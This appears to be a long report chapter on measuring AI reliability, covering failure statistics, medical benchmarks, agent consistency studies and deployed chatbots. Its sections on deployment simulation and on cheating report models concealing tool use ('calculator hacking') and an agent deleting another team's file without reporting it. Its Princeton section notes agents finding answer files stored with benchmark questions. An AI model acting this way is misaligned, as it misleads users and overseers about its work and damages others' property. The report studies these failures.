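A perfect score can therefore hide large differences in failure rate. A system that fails once in 10,000 conversations and one that fails once in 100,000 will probably both pass all 500 items, but at ten million conversations a day, the first will fail about 900 more times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same calculation and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures.

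### What a clean test can prove

If a system passes all *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a true failure rate of *p* passes every trial with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. That value is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

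After 500 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, which still allows 60,000 failures a day across ten million daily conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Marking that many answers is also a problem, because a marking model that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would flag 300 in 30,000 trials that contained no failures, and people would have to check them all.

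Trials are often not independent. The medical benchmark NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they come from 100 patient cases, each with ten variants that add details such as an unrelated past illness. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results for the same case. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + 10 × the correlation, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones.

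The trials must also resemble real use, since 30,000 safe answers to fully described cases say little about messages like the father's.

Even a realistic test can miss a flaw that affects many users at once. In a system that handles 10 million conversations a day, an average of one failure in 10,000 could mean 1,000 failures every day, or 99 days with none and then 100,000 in a single day. Even a very large test could not have measured Anthropic's routing fault if it was run before the fault began.

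### Forecasting from the worst questions

A model that answers a question safely once may answer it unsafely on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in a test of limited size. They estimated each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The most direct way to estimate it is to ask the same question hundreds of times and count how often the behaviour appears.

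Much of the risk comes from a few questions that are unusually likely to cause a failure. The highest failure probability in a set of questions tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows, so researchers can extrapolate it to larger sets.

For example, suppose the worst question in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in a thousand has one of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 should elicit a failure about 0.6% of the time (10⁻²·²⁵), and the worst in 100,000 about 2% (10⁻¹·⁶⁹).

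The researchers fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, to the ten worst questions in the test. Here *p* is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, and *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). They then use the line to estimate *p* for a much larger *n*.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

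Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. This result is more encouraging because users see whole replies.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten questions happen to be the worst in the test. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from a thousand test questions to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. Their test questions came from the same source as the questions they were forecasting, so the results don't show whether the forecasts would hold when the public asks about something else.

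Asking every question hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount needed by altering a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model produces a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT.

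Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A model's failure rate on one version of the father's message is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate on another. But the researchers could use estimates for a set of questions to predict the average and worst risk among untested questions.

### Replaying real conversations

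OpenAI can make test questions more realistic by taking them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as the unreleased model deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers used the results to forecast how the model would behave after release, then ran the same checks on real conversations after release to see whether the forecasts were right.

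In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and reported a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product.

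For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay was more useful when behaviour changed, giving the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day. OpenAI therefore keeps using adversarial tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke a failure. These tests can reveal a rare failure, but they don't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it.

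### Weighing failures by severity

A severity-weighted score penalizes worse mistakes more heavily. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test of medical triage, gives a 7-point penalty for completely missing a serious case and a 1-point penalty for escalating a harmless one.

Suppose two systems each see 100 serious and 100 harmless cases, and each gets 7 penalty points for every serious case it misses and 1 for every harmless case it escalates. The first misses two serious cases and escalates ten harmless ones, for a total of 24 points. The second misses no serious cases and escalates 20 harmless ones, for a total of 20. The second system makes more mistakes but does better under these weights. If the penalty for a missed serious case were only 3 points, the first system would do better, with 16 points against 20. The weights are a judgement about how many unnecessary hospital visits are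 worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* gives results for 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, though its lead over the next four was too small to be meaningful. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than a system that escalated every patient.

### Severe errors in medical consultations

NOHARM, built by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, rates the severity of the harm that individual pieces of medical advice could cause. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians selected cases and changed details to protect patients' privacy, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields.

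Eight language models then suggested actions a doctor might take in each case, including bad ones, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 options. Three board-certified physicians independently scored every option from 1 to 9. A score of 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and 1 means doing it could. Scores closer to the middle indicate milder harm, and 4 to 6 means the balance between benefit and harm is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

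In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion more slowly, after giving drugs to reduce the reaction.

The benchmark's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. That stability isn't evidence that a severe error does as much damage as 24 mild ones.

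The latest version of *First, do NOHARM* covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete.

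In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) give GPT-5.5's rate on NOHARM as 8.9%, the best among general-purpose models, and Llama 4 Maverick's as 24.5%, the worst. They treat these figures as evidence of danger to the public, but NOHARM's questions came from doctors, who might notice a missing test, and mostly concerned puzzling problems that were not urgent. No patient received the advice, and the NOHARM researchers warn against treating the rates as the frequency of harm in practice. The marking was also strict, often counting a step as missing if the answer only implied it.

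The 8.9% is therefore not the chance that GPT-5.5 will seriously harm the father's daughter. His question may be simpler than these cases, but he is less able than a doctor to spot what an answer leaves out. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that found unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. That study tested models from the time of GPT-4o.

The specialised clinical tools did better than general-purpose models on NOHARM, but the ranking is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity Ask came first in a July round that also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The head of its rival OpenEvidence questioned Doximity's score and objected to retests. *First, do NOHARM* reports that one company asked for a repeat because it had been updating its system, and gives both results. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes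 another contested study, in which general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence.

The NOHARM team also gave its cases to 101 American physicians in a randomised study. Each answered two cases with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but physicians who used it scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the model's.

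This comparison may favour the models, because language models suggested the options on the scoring list and complete written plans score higher. A busy doctor may not write down follow-up advice that a model routinely includes.

### How often people make the same mistakes

The father could phone a nurse instead, but nurses also misjudge urgency, which researchers have measured in several ways. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* compared the urgency that English telephone services assigned to callers with the hospital care they later received. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* used assessors' ratings of recorded calls. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* used calls to Dutch out-of-hours centres by people posing as patients. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a study of nurses working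 for groups of general practitioners.

| Calls studied | Share in which staff underestimated the urgency |
|---|---|
| English callers, judged by later hospital care | 1.7% |
| Recorded calls, rated by assessors | 3.7% for nurses, 7.3% for general practitioners |
| Nurses working for groups of general practitioners | 19% |
| Undercover calls in the Netherlands | 41% |

These rates differ partly because the studies define errors differently. The English figure includes only patients who later needed hospital care, and the recorded-call study left out mild underestimates. The Dutch callers described problems of low or moderate urgency, which staff are known to judge less accurately than emergencies.

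Error rates depend just as much on which patients are included. A review cited in *Triage Errors* found telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with urgent problems, and 46% in studies of high-risk groups. The Mount Sinai error rates for ChatGPT Health covered only emergencies, so comparing them with the 97% would make the chatbot look worse than it is. Even the figures for urgent and high-risk patients are only roughly comparable with results from written cases.

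The Dutch staff also asked too few questions, scoring 21% on average for those they were supposed to ask. Models that recommend bland food before asking about diabetes make a similar mistake.

A system could avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to hospital, but emergency departments would fill with patients who don't need them, such as children with colds. *Factors associated with undertriage* describes telephone triage as a balance between these two errors. No human service in the table would meet a standard of perfection. It is fairer to compare the chatbot with what the same people would do without it. Some would phone a nurse, and others would search the web or wait until morning.

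A chatbot with the same average error rate as nurses would still be less safe. A nurse who misunderstands a guideline gives bad advice only to the people who reach her, and a colleague may give the next caller better advice. A faulty update could cause a chatbot to give the same bad advice to every parent who asks about a fever that night.

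## Whether reliability rises with capability

Each new generation of models scores higher on benchmarks. If reliability rose just as fast, many of the failures described so far would fade without separate work as companies moved to newer models. At Princeton, Rabanser and colleagues tested this and concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, using a different definition of reliability, found that newer models were clearly more reliable.

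### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The second consists of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those in real messages. In other runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, or changed field names and date formats in the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

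Under the (2*p* − 1)² formula described earlier, an agent that succeeds on four of five attempts (*p* = 0.8) scores 0.36 for consistency. The first version of the paper used a different formula, which overstated the variation between five runs by a quarter. Any task without five identical outcomes got a negative score, which the software reset to zero, so four successes in five scored no better than three. The final version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, corrects the mistake.

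The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency averages three things: whether the agent gets the same result each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness averages the shares of its accuracy that the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when the wording changes.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

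Safety has its own score outside this average.

### What improved and what did not

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Recent models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled broken tools and renamed fields well, but some of them did much worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

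Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and many still succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Agents also remained poor at telling their successes from their failures. This ability improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, averages results over both benchmarks. The most accurate agent there succeeded 80.0% of the time but scored 0.54 on this ability, where random guessing would score 0.5.

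Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. One possible reason is that the airline software in τ-bench allows only a limited set of actions, while an agent on the open web, as in GAIA, can misread a question and take the wrong approach from the start. Princeton University's *Agent*, a page of results for GPT-5.5, lists the model's consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark, apparently GAIA, and 0.84 on the other.

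Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 τ-bench tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, and found that the 24 faulty tasks made agents look less accurate, less safe and much worse calibrated. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence appears overconfident if a wrong answer key causes it to be marked as failing. However, removing the faulty tasks did not reliably raise consistency, so wrong answer keys don't explain why consistency was low.

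### Comparing the two trends

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on comparing two different scales. On the dashboard, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but the lowest-ranked agent, which fails five tasks out of six, has only 31 points of reliability left to gain. The top agent achieves 58% of the possible gain in reliability, compared with about 70% in accuracy. This comparison is between the two ends of a ranking, not across time, but it shows how much of the apparent lag can come from the scales.

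The weakest agent's reliability score starts so high partly because the agent fails consistently. It scores 0.80 for getting the same result each time, while the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time. A model can therefore become less consistent as it improves from failing almost every time to succeeding half the time, even though customers would prefer the improved version.

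Predictability has the opposite bias, because it can rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting its own mistakes. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.5 if it is right half the time and 0.8 if it is right 80% of the time. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in reliability between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents. Some of the modest reliability gain that the Princeton group reports may therefore reflect only higher accuracy.

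The equal weights are also debatable. Getting the same result each time counts for one-ninth of the overall score, no more than using similar amounts of time and money, something a customer would never notice. An airline could reasonably choose different weights and get a different ranking. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective and advise companies to look at the separate measures.

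The study is also small. It has 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points. For each benchmark, the researchers ran every model through the same agent software, and different software can change the results a great deal. Princeton University's *HAL*, the same group's leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with Claude Code than with the group's own software. The group also had to repair its GAIA software, because agents could find the answers in a file stored with the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

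As of late November 2026, the newest model on the dashboard was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May. The Thinkingbox results described earlier include a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its average success rate was 12 points higher than GPT-5.2's, and its chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts was 35 points higher. Consistency improved more than average success, the reverse of the Princeton pattern, though this compares only one developer's models on one test.

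### Tasks within a model's reach

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how models perform with far more computing than tests usually allow. Their main experiment tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five hard benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included existing results for ten models on hacking challenges.

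A low token limit can make a model look less able than it is, because the model may reach the limit before it finishes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points to the average score.

McFadyen and colleagues then separated progress in capability from progress in reliability. They counted a task as within a model's capability if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. They defined reliability as the share of attempts at those tasks that succeeded. This table gives the estimated change in reliability from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

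| Benchmark | Subject | Change in reliability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | +61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | +22 |
| Hacking challenges | Computer security | +22 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by typed command | +15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | +10 |
| HealthBench (hard cases) | Medicine | +1 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, the benchmark most like the questions the public asks, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The marking may be part of the reason. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off, and they counted any answer scoring at least 0.38 out of 1 as a success. A fairly weak model, GPT-4o mini, did the marking.

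The test was also lenient, because a model could submit many answers in one attempt and succeed if any of them was right. The father of the feverish child would read only one reply. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

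Both studies can be right, because they count different things. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt ten tasks five times.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Five easier tasks | 4 of 5 attempts succeed | All succeed |
| Five harder tasks | All fail | 4 of 5 attempts succeed |
| Average success | 40% | 90% |
| Success on tasks within reach | 80% | 90% |
| Princeton measure of consistent results | 0.68 | 0.68 |

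The newer model is more reliable than the old one by the AI Security Institute's definition and equally consistent by Princeton's. It is inconsistent on the harder tasks, whereas the old model was inconsistent on the easier ones. Customers are far better off with the newer model, but as with the two airline assistants discussed earlier, the airline can no longer tell in advance which requests to send to a person.

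### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, the evaluator that had maintainers review AI-written fixes, also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%.

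GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR warns that it can't measure reliably above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even the enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that challenge the latest models. The estimates have also become sensitive to method. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

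METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If today's models complete a task half the time and this trend continues, later models will complete it 80% of the time after a fairly steady delay. This is good evidence that reliability on a fixed task rises with capability, at least for software work with clear instructions, which is most of what METR tests.

An 80% success rate is still far too low for work that nobody checks, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The curve relating success rate to task length gives a rough estimate. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, or a little over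 three hours. Its 99% horizon would then be about five minutes. The one-fifth ratio is invented for illustration, and the real curve may have a different shape for very short tasks.

METR also looked at whether failures recur on the same tasks. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures on these tasks were therefore predictable from earlier attempts.

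### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Models of similar strength can also behave very differently. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

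OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon are both among the newest models from leading developers, but Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter as well as a model's general ability. The test can't show which choices made the difference.

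This matters for benchmark scores because an automatic marker may count a cheat as a success. A company comparing two customer-service agents by the share of complaints they close could choose the one that closes complaints without resolving them.

### Whether more capability will be enough

At the limit, capability brings reliability, because a model that never fails is consistent and can correctly report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but answer that current models are far from perfect, and that evaluators keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so there will always be failures to study. That reply is stronger for research than for many consumer uses, because refund requests and the question about the fever don't get harder when a new model comes out. On fixed jobs like these, results from METR and the AI Security Institute give good reason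 to expect fewer failures with each generation, although the HealthBench results suggest that medicine may not follow the pattern.

In *New Paper*, a post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how they might be wrong. Reliability could be rising more slowly than accuracy but still quickly. If the trend in their first results continued linearly, agents would be completely reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable failures stop mattering once they are rare enough, and put that point between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without human checks.

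Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliable a system has to be and how fast its failure rate falls. Raising reliability from 90% to 99.9% means cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.1%, which takes nearly seven halvings. That would take a little over three years if the failure rate halves every six months, and nearly seven years if it halves every year.

The argument for training models directly for reliability is that progress has been uneven. Calibration and safety improved, while consistency and the ability to spot failures barely did. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, though companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it. The differences in cheating between developers' models fit that explanation. So does the finding that recent models still lost many points on tasks they could otherwise do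 when the request arrived in pieces instead of all at once.

Even if greater capability eventually makes systems reliable, reliability must be measured separately to know when that has happened. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The Princeton study's repeated runs on τ-bench totaled 130 per model.

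## Results from systems in public use

Companies and governments release AI systems to the public long before anyone has run thousands of trials on them, so much of the evidence about their performance comes from after release. A lawsuit such as the Raines' case against OpenAI can establish what a chatbot wrote to one person, but not how often it writes such things. An audit, such as the test of answers about voting before the midterms, gives an error rate, but only for the questions the auditors chose. Researchers need a comparison group, like the one in the Oxford trial, to learn whether using a system leaves people better off. Companies' own figures cover far more conversations than lawsuits, audits or trials do, but the companies decide what to count and whether to publish it.

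### The Air Canada ruling

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page it linked to stated that the airline does not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week and spent months trying to get the money.

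In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.

Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted every point. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

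The ruling is weak evidence about language models, although it is often cited as an example of AI failure. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have displayed a stored answer that an employee had written incorrectly.

The ruling matters mainly for who pays when a chatbot is wrong. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning about reliance applies to any kind of chatbot, because it rests on the fact that Moffatt had no way of knowing that the web page was right and the chatbot wrong.

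### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. A month later, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, they resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

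The fall in repeat enquiries is the most useful of these figures, because a customer who gets a wrong answer often has to come back. But some customers give up instead, which would also lower the number. The comparison of conversation times is harder to interpret, because if the assistant mostly took simple questions, its conversations would have been shorter than the average human agent's even if it worked no better.

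In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality", and he promised to invest in human support. Fortune (2025) also quoted a spokesperson who said Klarna was "very much still AI-first", although many people took Siemiatkowski's remarks as an admission that the assistant had failed. The company was still not replacing most employees who left, but it was making an exception for freelance customer-service agents.

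Klarna has since expanded the assistant's work. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The company has also been recruiting its own customers as human agents who can log in when demand rises. According to the trade publication CX Today, AI handles routine requests and people handle delicate or high-stakes ones. Siemiatkowski gave no error rate with his remark about quality, so the change of policy can't show whether the assistant gave wrong answers or customers simply wanted to talk to a person.

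In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

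Both accounts of the calls could be true. The voice bot may have done what the bank said it did without removing the need for 45 staff. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day. At that rate, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week is less than 1% of the total, so a small rise in other calls would have offset it.

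The bank later built a larger system with Microsoft. By July 2026 the system handled more than two million phone and messaging conversations a month. A central agent first identifies what the customer wants. A chatbot answers simple questions, and a document search answers those that depend on public information. Regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow fixed steps, which give the model less freedom to vary its responses. If a customer's words suggest vulnerability, the system passes the conversation to a human specialist, including what the customer has already written.

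The bank reported that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended with a resolution in the messaging channel. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* repeats the figure, and Microsoft has published a favourable account of the project, but neither is an independent check. The percentage covers only self-service messages and measures where a conversation ended, not whether the answer was correct. Depending on how the bank counts, it could include customers who gave up as successes.

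Still, 84.6% is far above the 23.8% that GPT-5 scored without tools on CirrusBench's tickets. Those tickets came from customers whose technical problems had needed a human agent, whereas a bank's messages include many easy questions. A benchmark of only hard cases can make a system look much less useful than it is in ordinary service.

### Government chatbots

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. The Markup (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, discussed the Air Canada incident at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

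In 2024, reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's MyCity chatbot. Its answers wrongly stated that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, and it stated that shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020. The ban was three years old when the chatbot launched, so a recent rule change can't explain that error.

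The reporters chose their own questions, so their test can't be used to estimate an overall error rate. But the minimum wage is among the first things a new employer needs to know, and a system that gets it wrong is unfit for the job, however accurate it is on average.

The city then added warnings against treating the answers as legal advice. It improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

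New York has continued to use AI. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes an app that lets residents upload a photo of a problem and uses Microsoft's software to match it to the right kind of service request. Another tool helps staff check videos of idling vehicles that residents send in. These tasks are much narrower than answering any question about city rules, but the tools may still make mistakes. A new office was supposed to assess such tools and hear complaints from the public by June 2026, but a month later there was no sign that it existed.

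The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted President Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot soon stopped answering some political questions but continued to debunk other claims by Trump. The change led to speculation that the administration had intervened.

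Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that, on the day after the launch, some users got answers about the election and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, while others got refusals. Random variation, differences in wording or an update during the day could each produce that pattern. Only someone with the operator's records could tell which one did. Whatever the cause, two people with the same question could get different information from their government.

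In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder (2026), a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, reports putting 37 questions to the same chatbot on autism, vaccines and other subjects. It answered some correctly and others incorrectly. A doctor's questions on contested subjects can expose particular errors, but they provide little evidence of how the chatbot handles a query about passport fees.

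America.gov's chatbot is advertised as answering only from official government sources. That should reduce invented answers, but its accuracy also depends on what agencies publish. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who has long disputed mainstream advice on vaccines. If an agency's page contained an error, the chatbot could quote it accurately and still mislead the reader. That reply would pass a test that only compares answers with their sources.

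### Audits of news and health answers

Larger audits can estimate error rates, though the rates still depend on the choice of questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of all the answers and in 76% of Gemini's, the highest share of the four.

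That 45% includes answers the journalists marked down for poor sourcing, missing context or presenting opinion as fact, as well as for inaccuracy. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, found in 31% of answers. The journalists found major problems with accuracy in 20%, which is less than half the figure in the headlines but still a high rate for people who use a chatbot to follow the news.

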